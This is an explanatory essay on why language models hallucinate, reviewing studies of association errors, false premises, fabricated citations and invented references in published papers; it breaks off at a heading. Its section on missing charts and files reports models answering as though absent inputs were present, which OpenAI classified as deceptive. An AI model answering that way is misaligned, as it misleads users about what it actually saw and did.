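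Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, invented 50 pairs of people, with four facts shared within each pair. They then trained existing models on measured doses of text that linked one of the shared facts to one person more often than to the other. The models came to favor the person with the stronger link, and did so more as the dose increased. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. On the researchers' preference score, Ministral-3 rose from 0.013 with no dose to 0.564 with the full dose, while Llama-3.2 rose from 0.002 to only 0.064.

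### Tracing a falsehood back to the prompt

These experiments show that associations can cause errors, but not whether they caused a given error in an ordinary model. The most useful work on that question is *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, by Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025). It replaces Marcus's templates with the looser idea of a *subsequence*, which is any selection of words from the text in their original order, with or without gaps. Its example is a sentence about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". The open model Olmo-7B completes it with "Elton John", who is English. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes that completion even more likely. Elton John composed songs for the film, and the word "never" does little to weaken the connection.

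They define the association between a piece of output *o* and a subsequence *s* of the prompt as

Ψ(o, s) = log [ probability of *o* when the prompt contains *s* ÷ probability of *o* in general ].

Suppose a name appears in one answer in 1,000 overall, but in one in ten when the prompt mentions a certain film. The ratio is 100, and Ψ is its logarithm. If the subsequences act independently, which is a simplification, their Ψ scores add up. If a true and a false ending are equally common overall, the chatbot is then more likely to produce the one with the larger total.

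This arithmetic also explains why the number of bears varied from chat to chat. If one false ending has a much stronger association than the true one, the model should make the same mistake every time. If all the associations are weak, the answer depends on chance and varies.

Sun and colleagues searched for the words in a prompt that were responsible for a particular falsehood. They made hundreds of variants of the prompt, replacing some of its tokens, and identified the subsequence that most reliably accompanied the falsehood. They then kept only that subsequence, at half the length of the prompt, and filled the gaps in four ways, including with random tokens. The falsehood recurred in 46.5 per cent of trials with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5 per cent with Olmo-7B, compared with 19.8 and 27.5 per cent for the best rival method. In one case, they gave GPT-4o only the web address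 of a scientific paper and asked for a summary. The model described a famous but unrelated paper on an optimisation method called Adam. It still mentioned Adam when fragments of the address were placed among random words in several languages.

Olmo's training text is public, so the group could look for the source of these triggers. They counted how many of the documents containing a trigger also contained the false output. That share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the falsehood in the model. This is strong evidence that particular falsehoods reflect particular patterns in the training text. The evidence is weaker for biographies, the kind of output that Marcus writes about, where triggers reproduced the falsehood only 29 per cent of the time with Llama and 17 per cent with Olmo.

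### Familiar does not mean famous

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) argue roughly that models fall back on famous names. They asked six models about film directors, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players, and measured popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia had a page on the person or city. Depending on the subject, between about 40 and 70 per cent of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right one.

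That is less impressive than it sounds, because a name drawn at random from the answers to the other questions would also be more famous than the right one about half the time. For films, ChatGPT's wrong directors were typically less famous than the right ones, with pages in a median of 5 languages compared with 21. Only for birthplaces were the wrong answers clearly more famous, with a median of 186 languages for the wrong cities and 75 for the right ones.

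Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found no fame effect in newer models either. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 to choose between the two. A simplified example is asking whether a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Error rates ran from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent, depending on the model and how much it reasoned before answering. In every setting, errors were rarer when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. The group concludes that the errors come from specific associations between a person and a certain award, institution or field. That fits Sun's triggers and the surname experiment, but the group could not confirm it without access to the models'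 training text.

A result from medicine is harder to fit with this explanation. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models supply the catalogue codes of medical concepts, and compared how often they invented a code with how often the concept occurs in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation was close to zero (−0.04). The summaries may have been the wrong place to count, because doctors often write about common complaints without including their codes, and a model can only learn a code from text that contains it. Even so, the study doesn't support the idea that models are less likely to invent codes for common concepts.

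### Facts that the model could have used

To test whether the models lacked the necessary facts, Hu and colleagues also asked a separate question about each scientist in a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist in 23.9 per cent of cases, and in 61 per cent of those it answered both separate questions correctly. Marcus's remark about Wikipedia applies here, since the information was available and the model did not use it.

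Extra reasoning sometimes works as a check in such models, though not reliably, so his premise that nothing checks the result is too sweeping. Claude's error rate fell to 6.2 per cent on the high setting, where it writes out more reasoning before it answers. GPT-5.2 improved only from 11.8 to 10.3 per cent, and Gemini got slightly worse. Putting both scientists' profiles into the prompt worked much better. Six of the eight settings then produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4 per cent.

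Correct answers also depend on associations. Tong and colleagues blanked out single keywords in the questions about scientists and measured how far the model's preference moved. It moved about as far when the original answer was right (0.50) as when it was wrong (0.45). But the keywords pulled in opposite directions more often for wrong answers (19.3 per cent of keyword pairs) than for right ones (13.7 per cent). Association is therefore not itself the defect, since a model that stopped associating "Spinal Tap" with "Shearer" would lose the true parts of his biography along with the false ones.

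### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

In the experiments so far, the model introduced the error in response to a sound question, but Smith's request for the bears' names already contained an error. Such a *false presupposition* should be treated as a separate cause, because it can lead a model to a false answer even when the model has the right information.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) paired each of 25 facts with a matching falsehood and presented the falsehood to Minerva-7B, a small language model, in five framings. The model went along with the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the question presupposed it, but for 3 when the prompt stated it openly as a premise. Both framings used the same facts, so ignorance cannot explain the difference.

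*PhantomBench* shows the same gap on a larger scale. Its creators made 62,411 nonexistent terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, and kept only those that appeared nowhere in a collection of over three billion documents. The results include "urodynamic carotid stenosis" and the "Delta Air train crash". Here is how often four models treated the invented terms as real, depending on the question:

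| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where does it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |

Presupposition does not fully explain the inventions, since Llama almost never named a place for a nonexistent term. The researchers suggest that questions about meaning draw more inventions because so many answers would sound reasonable. They also read 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer, and found that 11 contained some other falsehood.

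The data scientist Teresa Kubacka, whose doctoral work was in physics, had done something similar by hand in December 2022. She asked ChatGPT about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up. Electromagnons are real excitations in certain magnetic materials, and "cycloidal" is a real description of the magnetic order in some of them. ChatGPT explained the phenomenon and cited publications. The answer was so specific that she checked whether she had accidentally described something real, but she had not, and the publications did not exist.

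The association account explains the content of that answer well, because each word in the term is associated with the right area of physics. It is less clear what the model should have done. Even Kubacka, an expert, had to look the term up. Physicists form new terms in this way, and a model that rejected every unfamiliar combination would also reject real but obscure ones. *PhantomBench* found that models do treat the two similarly, with a correlation of 0.78 between their rates of declining to answer about nonexistent concepts and about rare ones.

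In April 2025, people discovered that if they typed a nonsense sentence into Google followed by the word "meaning", AI Overviews would often explain it as a traditional saying. "You can't lick a badger twice", for example, supposedly meant that you cannot trick the same person a second time. That is a fairly good interpretation, and a person who had to guess would probably offer the same one, but the explanation falsely implied that people use the saying. Google's system could also search the web, and the absence of the saying there might have indicated that it was invented.

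False presuppositions are also common in real users' questions. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE, a collection from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, contain one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared 500 of these with 500 sound questions from the same collection and found that models answered both kinds equally fluently. Asking the model directly whether a question was sound did not help much. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average rating of 0.93 and the others 0.84. Real people's mistaken assumptions are evidently harder for models to detect than made-up diseases.

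Results vary widely across other tests from 2026. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested a range of models on 350 questions with false premises about quantum computing. One question, for example, assumed that Shor's algorithm solves every problem in a notoriously hard class. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 65.7 per cent correct, compared with 79.7 per cent on ordinary open-ended questions. The two sets contain different questions, so some of that gap may be due to a difference in difficulty. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small model that runs on users' own devices and found that it invented answers to 69.1 per cent of 110 questions with false premises. Comparable versions of Gemma and Llama did so for about 26 and 13 per cent.

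### Whether models do anything except associate words

Marcus makes a stronger claim than the association account requires. He writes that language models do not know what a nationality is or who Shearer is, and that "they know which words predict which other words". Smith has long argued, similarly, that such programs do not know what words mean and so cannot tell true statements from false ones.

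This correctly describes the training task but leaves open what a model learns in order to do it well. In a text about *Spinal Tap*, for example, knowing who played Derek Smalls is very useful for predicting the next word.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Xiao Zhang, 2024) offers evidence for both sides. As Marcus would predict, models that learn new facts from a limited amount of plain text tend to learn mere co-occurrence, which is enough for simple questions but fails when the model has to reason with the fact. When the training text only implied the fact, however, the models learned a factual association that they could use in various reasoning tasks, so they can learn more than which words go together. Co-occurrence was stored in the middle layers of the network and factual association in the lower ones.

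The scientists' profiles are also a problem for the strong claim. A profile repeats the names and awards that had misled the model, so a program that merely followed associations should have kept making mistakes. Instead, the errors nearly vanished. Gemini 3.6 Flash likewise recognised 94 per cent of the invented terms as nonexistent when asked whether they existed. In 25 of Minerva's 29 errors across all five framings, the researchers could read the correct answer from the model's internal activity while it was writing the false one.

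The claim that a model has "no grasp of truth" is therefore too strong if it means that nothing inside the model distinguishes true statements from false ones, but reasonable if it means that any such distinction may not affect the answer. Whether any of this counts as knowing what a nationality is depends on how knowledge is defined, which these experiments cannot settle.

Associations can explain why ChatGPT called the bears Belka and Strelka, but they don't fully explain why it named them instead of saying that there were no bears. Part of the reason may be that a strong association makes "I don't know" less likely, as it did in the surname experiment. That can't be the main reason, because models that presumably learned from much the same public text differ enormously in how readily they object to a question with a false premise.

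The clearest figures come from BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsensical questions written in real technical vocabulary. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, describes the test on its site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected the nonsense 91 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 48 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37 per cent and GPT-4o mini 2 per cent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that judged the answers, which is not ideal, but the gaps are large. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025.

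The associations between English words are unlikely to have changed that much between two versions of Claude. Arena concludes that developers can train a model to object, but that size and reasoning alone are not enough. For several families of models, more reasoning made the results worse. Arena tentatively suggests that training in reasoning rewards a model for solving whatever problem it gets, so the model uses the extra reasoning to construct an answer.

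## Which parts of an invented citation are false, and what makes one likely

The association account fits references especially well, because they follow a stricter template than biographies do. Authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages come in a fixed order, which appears at the end of nearly every scholarly article in a model's training data, while any particular reference may appear only a few times. A model can therefore learn the format almost perfectly but have few of the details needed to fill it in, as with the birthdays of obscure people.

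A reference also has many details that can go wrong. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of getting each of seven details right, and the chances were independent, only 48 per cent of its references (0.9⁷) would be free of errors.

### Real parts in false combinations

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The results included a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The article doesn't exist, but Chitturi and Raghunathan are real researchers, the cited journal is real, and another paper's title begins with "RFM and CLV:". Only the rest of the title and the numbers in the citation seem to be invented.

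The journal is usually the most reliable part of an invented citation. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had two versions of ChatGPT write 84 short papers on subjects such as e-cigarettes and Stonehenge, and looked up all 636 references. Only 2 per cent of the nonexistent articles were in nonexistent journals, and every nonexistent book had a real publisher. One would expect this from the training text, where a journal's name appears in thousands of references and an article's title in far fewer. Book chapters were an exception, as four of GPT-3.5's seven invented chapters were in books that did not exist either.

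When the cited work was real, the numbers in the citation were most likely to be wrong. GPT-4 gave a wrong volume, issue or page for 13 per cent of real articles and chapters, but a wrong title for only 3 per cent of real works.

An invented reference can include a working link. Most journal articles have a digital object identifier, or DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article online. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found DOIs on 33 invented references. Twelve led nowhere, and the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Many publishers create DOIs in a regular pattern, so a made-up one in the right form can easily belong to something else. An author or reviewer who only checks that the link works will miss the problem, and some invented references end up in published papers.

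ChatGPT also imitated other kinds of scholarly writing. Five of the 84 papers that Walters and Wilder requested as literature reviews were instead reports of experiments, with invented methods and results. One of them included correlation coefficients and *p* values. Another paper came with a warning that its bibliography entries were samples and did not represent actual sources.

### Early counts and unfamiliar subjects

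Walters and Wilder generated their papers in April 2023, when GPT-3.5 was the free version of ChatGPT and GPT-4 the paid one. Of GPT-3.5's 222 references, 55 per cent were fabricated, compared with 18 per cent of GPT-4's 414. Across six earlier studies, mostly in medicine, 51 per cent of 732 references were fabricated. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The rates also depended a good deal on the type of work cited. With GPT-3.5, 73 per cent of the articles were fabricated but only 23 per cent of the books.

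Linardon and colleagues wanted to know whether the subject matters within a single field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, for literature reviews on three mental disorders: depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. Researchers have written far more about depression than about the other two. Each disorder got a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments, and each prompt asked for at least 20 references. Of the 176 references that GPT-4o produced, 35 (19.9 per cent) were fabricated:

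| Disorder | General review | Digital treatments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 14 of 48 (29%) |

Citations on depression were more reliable in both kinds of review, which is decent evidence that familiarity helps. The effect of specialisation is much less clear. Citations in the specialised review were much worse for binge eating disorder but somewhat better for body dysmorphic disorder, although body dysmorphic disorder had the fewest trials of digital treatments to cite.

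The study's statistical tests treat the 176 references as independent observations, but the references come from only six answers. Each new reference also depends on the ones already in the text, so running the same six prompts again might give rather different numbers.

Corrupted references were more common than fabricated ones. Of the 176 references, 35 were fabricated, while 64 of the 141 references to real publications had at least one error. The study's abstract says 59 per cent of the real references on body dysmorphic disorder were accurate, but the counts in its results add up to 10 of 34, or 29 per cent. The abstract also says nearly two-thirds of all references were fabricated or inaccurate, but the counts add up to 99 of 176, or 56 per cent.

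A more recent count comes from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 27 per cent of the references from a GPT model and 50 per cent of those from Grok did not exist. The invented references included clinical trials and updates to treatment guidelines. Many had plausible authors, a familiar journal and coherent volume and page numbers, so a doctor could not have recognised them as fake without looking them up.

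### When a model recalls a reference exactly

If accuracy depends on familiarity, chatbots should cite famous papers correctly more often than obscure ones. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science subjects. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 cited real papers but contained errors, and 17 cited papers that do not exist.

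Niimi used each real paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often the paper appears in training text. A separate program scored how closely the generated reference matched the true one, with 1 for a near-perfect match. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). A curve fitted to the results had its midpoint at about 90 citations, and the least cited paper in the near-perfect group had 1,248. A paper whose reference occurs only once in the training text, a singleton fact, would be far below either number.

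Niimi treats 1,248 citations as the threshold above which the model reproduces references almost word for word. Reading that number as a minimum is safer, because the model made errors in references to some papers with many more citations. The paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model search results to work from, had 12,218 citations, but GPT-4.1 got its year, place of publication and last author wrong.

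The most cited paper that GPT-4.1 cited incorrectly was "Generative adversarial networks", a 2020 article by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with 19,612 citations. The model called it "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The first half is the title of an earlier paper by the same group. The second half is the subtitle of a well-known survey of another subject that Yoshua Bengio, one of Goodfellow's co-authors, wrote with two other people. Niimi attributes the mistake to interference between similar records. Nobody has traced how the model produced this title, but it looks very much like the combined associations in the earlier experiments.

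Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate from fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals only began to come out right at around 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a paper's title and first author in many places, while page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

The year had almost no correlation with the citation count (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when a subject was most active. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked for "recent" papers and gave 2023 as the example year in a template. The wrong year is 2023 in all four of the faulty references that Niimi analyses in detail. Models can evidently learn years, since the GPT-4 references that Walters and Wilder checked had the right year for 84 per cent of real works.

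These results also explain how ChatGPT could get some references right in the older study. Prediction alone will reproduce a reference exactly if it appeared often enough in the model's training data, so no special copying mechanism is necessary. Walters and Wilder had suggested that ChatGPT might treat references as a special kind of text to copy exactly, because they reasoned that all of its references should be wrong if it only predicted words.

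Niimi's figures come from one model and one field, and the model chose which papers to cite. Half of those papers had more than about 800 citations, so the results are likely to be worse for neglected subjects.

### Ten models and 69,557 references

In a much larger test, Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten small and medium-sized models without web search for papers on about a hundred subjects in four fields. A program then looked up each of the 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title and up to 20 each for the authors and the year.

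Naser counts every reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated, which gives an overall rate of 41.7 per cent. The last column below shows the rates with a looser cutoff of 65.

| Model | References | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
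| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The cutoff matters so much because the score does not separate corrupted references from fabricated ones. Suppose a model keeps the authors and year of the imaginary article "Nest sites of the grey wagtail on upland streams" but invents the title "Winter diet of the grey wagtail on upland streams". The two titles share seven of their eleven different words, which is worth 38 points, and the authors and year add 40, for a total of 78. The reference with the garbled title "Nesting sites of grey wagtails in upland streams" shares five of twelve title words with the original and scores 65 in total. The reference to an invented article therefore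 scores higher than the garbled reference to the real one, and the stricter cutoff counts both as hallucinations.

Most references with middling scores were probably real. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them. It also found 8 of 75 that scored lower. If those shares hold for the whole collection, about 17 per cent of the references were to works that do not exist or could not be found. That is well below 41.7 per cent, but the estimate relies on small samples and on the judgement of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

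Some comparisons hold under both cutoffs. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate either way and improved on GPT-4o-mini, while Claude 4.5 Haiku did worse than its predecessor. In both families where Naser compared two sizes, the larger model did better. Much of the ranking is less stable. For example, Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth place to last when the cutoff changes.

The differences between fields fit the idea that a reference must appear often in a model's training data for the model to reproduce it correctly. With the stricter cutoff, the rate was 26.6 per cent for AI, 39.4 per cent for biomedicine, 41.8 per cent for climate and environmental science, and 50.1 per cent for structural engineering. AI researchers publish much of their work free online, while structural engineers mostly use subscription journals. The papers that the program confirmed were also heavily cited. The typical one had between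 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields.

Naser also found that all ten models hallucinated more when asked for recent work. The hallucination rate was 74.1 per cent when the prompt asked for recent advances from 2020 to 2025, and 55.0 per cent when it asked for the most important and influential papers. This is probably because new papers have had less time to appear in other people's writing, and some came out after the models' training. Even with web search, the models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study were 27.7 percentage points less accurate on the details of recent papers than on those of highly cited ones.

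The sizes of the two framing rates are harder to accept because they are inconsistent with the table. If every reference came from one prompt or the other, the overall rate would be between 55.0 and 74.1 per cent, but it is 41.7 per cent. Only one model in the table has a rate above 55.0 per cent.

One likely reason is a third kind of prompt, which listed real papers and asked the model to choose the five most relevant. Nearly all of those choices would exist, so including them would lower the rates in the table. Alternatively, the framing comparison may have counted each title only once, which would raise the rate because real references recur from answer to answer while invented ones vary. The published test statistic for the comparison fits a pool of about 23,000 references, if the two prompts contributed equally. The framing rates therefore probably come from only part of the collection,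 but the statistic does not show which part.

The two GPT-5 models wrote fewer than half as many references as most of the others. Naser suggests that they may cite only when confident. But if the totals include choices from supplied lists, those choices would make up a larger share of the GPT-5 models' references and could account for part of their low fabrication rates.

The same doubt applies to the study's practical advice, which is to ask several models and trust the references their answers have in common. Of the titles given by only one model, 16.5 per cent matched a real publication, compared with 95.6 per cent of those given by three or more. Asking one model three times also helped. In that test, 88.9 per cent of the references that appeared in at least two answers were real, compared with 28.6 per cent of those that appeared once. The idea is sound because inventions tend to vary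 between answers, as the number of Russian space bears did. But models that choose from the same list of real papers will give some of the same references, so the filter may work less well for references from memory.

### Whether the request is to blame

The models gave no formal references in another 3,030 answers, where they only had to explain a subject. Naser concludes that hallucinated citations are "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", and that the remedy is to manage prompts and check the results.

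The control is weaker than it sounds because its instructions told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references. The result shows that models can follow that instruction, but not what they would do if someone asked for an explanation without mentioning references.

Even if a neutral prompt had the same result, it would only show that models need a request before they cite anything. DeepSeek gave no wrong birthdays for Kalai until somebody asked for one, but that is a poor reason to blame the question. The models in the audit all received the same requests, and their rates differed fivefold under the stricter cutoff, so something about the models must explain the difference.

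The prompt's wording could still have increased fabrication. It told models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight, so a model that could recall only five had to break one of the two instructions. In the test by Jackson and colleagues, where the prompt allowed models to decline, Claude 4.5 Haiku usually did so when it lacked the right answer. Here, it had the highest fabrication rate under the stricter cutoff. The tasks are too different for this comparison to prove much. A proper test would give the same models the same subjects with and without the minimum of eight.

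### Charts and files that never arrived

OpenAI has run a test of roughly that kind, with missing images instead of references. A user may ask a chatbot about a picture or file they forgot to attach, and the chatbot may answer as if it were there. As with a reference, the model can produce the form of an answer but lacks the contents. Unlike with a reference, failed recall can't explain the error, because the missing material was never in the model's input.

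OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with all the charts removed. OpenAI classified the older o3 model's responses as deceptive in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In a similar test where the web browser returned only errors, the rate fell from 61 to 11 per cent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs or broken tools, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them.

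The improvement did not last. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, the rate depended heavily on how strictly the prompt fixed the form of the answer:

| Form of the answer | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over abstaining. An answer such as "there is no chart" would have broken the instruction because it is not an integer. This explains the difference between the two GPT-5.2 figures, but not why the lenient rate is still 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's. OpenAI says strict prompts were only part of the reason.

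This is better evidence that a request can cause inventions than anything in the citation audit, because the rate changed when the wording did. But the same change of wording made practically no difference to GPT-5.1. A strict request is therefore dangerous only for a model whose training makes it favour the required form over admitting that something is missing. A demand for eight references in a fixed format may well have the same effect, though nobody has tested that here.

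Other companies' models also describe images they weren't given. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* covers a Stanford study in which GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed descriptions and even medical diagnoses without an image. On common tests of image understanding, such models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual scores when the researchers left the images out, so many of the questions must be answerable from their wording or from general knowledge. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model received the image, and someone who forgets to attach a scan may still get a plausible diagnosis.

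## How invented references enter published work and return as sources

Laboratory tests measure fabricated references in a chatbot's raw answers. Published work contains far fewer, as expected, since an author has to accept an answer before it reaches print, and an editor and reviewers usually see it too. But the number of fabricated references in published work has grown quickly since 2023, and some now serve as apparent evidence that the works they cite exist.

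Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that Maxim Topaz, who leads a team at Columbia University developing AI for healthcare, used an AI tool to polish a paper's grammar and formatting. A few weeks after he submitted the paper, the journal asked him about a reference to a source that did not exist. The tool had silently inserted it, and Topaz hadn't noticed, even though he knew about hallucinations. He later led one of two very large audits of published references.

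### 111 million references

In the other study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four online collections. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law) hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. The fourth collection, PubMed Central, holds journal articles in medicine and biology, and the group used a random tenth of the recent ones.

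A program searched two scholarly databases for the titles and found 95.1 per cent of them. A small OpenAI model then removed references to things like news articles and policy documents, and corrected titles the program had misread. That left 1.54 per cent of the references, which the group looked up in Google Scholar.

Some real works can't be found even with this search, such as articles with translated titles in obscure journals. The group therefore measured how common untraceable titles were before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and counted only the increase since then as hallucinations. If 5 references in 1,000 were untraceable in 2021 and 8 in 1,000 are in 2025, the estimate is 3 hallucinated references in 1,000, though the method can't identify which of the 8 they are.

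These are the estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data:

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The group fitted an exponential growth curve to the monthly numbers, extended it to December, and arrived at 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. "About 150,000" would be fairer, because four months of that year are projected and nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. There the group evidently multiplied the count in its sample by ten, since the sample averages fewer than 300,000 references a month. SSRN's high rate also needs some caution, because the two figures in its row imply that the rate is based on about 40,000 references, roughly a tenth of SSRN's monthly average.

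Other causes of untraceable titles, such as a boom in paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) or recent works that the databases had not yet indexed, could also have contributed to the increase after 2022. The best evidence that chatbots are mainly responsible is that arXiv subfields with more AI-written abstracts tended to have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). The same was true of individual papers. Programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, but random mistakes would weaken such a correlation, not create one.

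The steepest rise began in mid-2024, some eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz's team found the same delay in medical journals and points out that an article takes 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. That can't explain the delay on arXiv, where papers normally appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was new AI research tools that search the web and compile citations automatically. If this guess is right, the arrival of web search made the problem worse in practice, because people began to let the program do the whole job.

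The hallucinated references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references are untraceable grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half are untraceable grew by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. Most affected papers therefore look ordinary, with a bad reference or two among forty good ones. Reviewers are much less likely to notice these than a wholly invented bibliography.

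### Who cites them and who gets the credit

To study the people involved, Zhao and colleagues had to work with probabilities, since they could not identify individual inventions. They gave each untraceable reference a probability *p* of being a hallucination:

p = ε ÷ (ε + u)

Here *u* is the share of references that were untraceable before ChatGPT and ε is the increase since then. In the example above, *p* is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5 per cent. A regression then used these probabilities to separate the effect of hallucinated references from that of ordinary untraceable ones.

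People who cite hallucinated references tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last-named author on a paper with untraceable references had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than the last-named author on a comparable paper without them. In PubMed Central the difference was 27 per cent. Small teams and single authors also had higher rates of hallucinated references than large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the bibliography.

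By 2025 these authors had almost caught up with the comparison group's publication rate. The research group reads this as a sign that AI lets inexperienced or careless researchers produce a lot of unreliable work. That may be so, but the way the authors were selected offers another explanation for part of the increase. Somebody who published ten papers in 2025 had ten chances to include a bad reference, so the method will tend to pick out people who were prolific that year.

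Hallucinated references tend to credit researchers who are already prominent. Many of the names in them match no existing researcher, and a match was 22 per cent less likely than for names in real references. When a name did match, however, that researcher had on average 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than the researchers in real references from the same month and field. Male names were also more common by 6.4 percentage points, at about 91 per cent instead of 84. The association account would predict this, because a prominent researcher's name appears near the vocabulary of the field in far more documents than a beginner's does.

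In papers with invented citations, the real references also favoured prominent authors. This matters more than the pattern in the invented ones, because a citation to a nonexistent article does little for anyone's career. Zhao and colleagues take the pattern in the real references as a hint that chatbots steer attention towards famous researchers even when every reference is correct. But they matched these papers to others by date, subfield and length of reference list, not by the authors' experience. Beginners may well cite famous researchers more often, with or without a chatbot.

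### What moderators and journals let through

The group obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2 per cent of the references in these submissions were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8 per cent of the nonexistent citations submitted to arXiv passed moderation and appeared on the site. This is a weak criticism of the moderators, because their job does not include systematically checking reference lists. They reject poor manuscripts for other reasons, and poor manuscripts tend to have more fabricated references.

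Journals did not do much better, even with reviewers and copy editors. The group checked the published versions in PubMed Central of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references, and estimated that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references were still there.

The 85.3 per cent figure applies only to papers that a journal accepted. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with at least one untraceable reference, 3,992 had appeared in a journal or conference by December 2025. Journals may have rejected some of the others for unrelated reasons, which would mean that peer review kept out more fabricated references than the figure suggests.

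Rates were clearly higher in the least influential tenth of medical journals and clearly lower in the most influential tenth. Between those extremes, they varied from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no obvious pattern.

### Why the *Lancet* audit found so few

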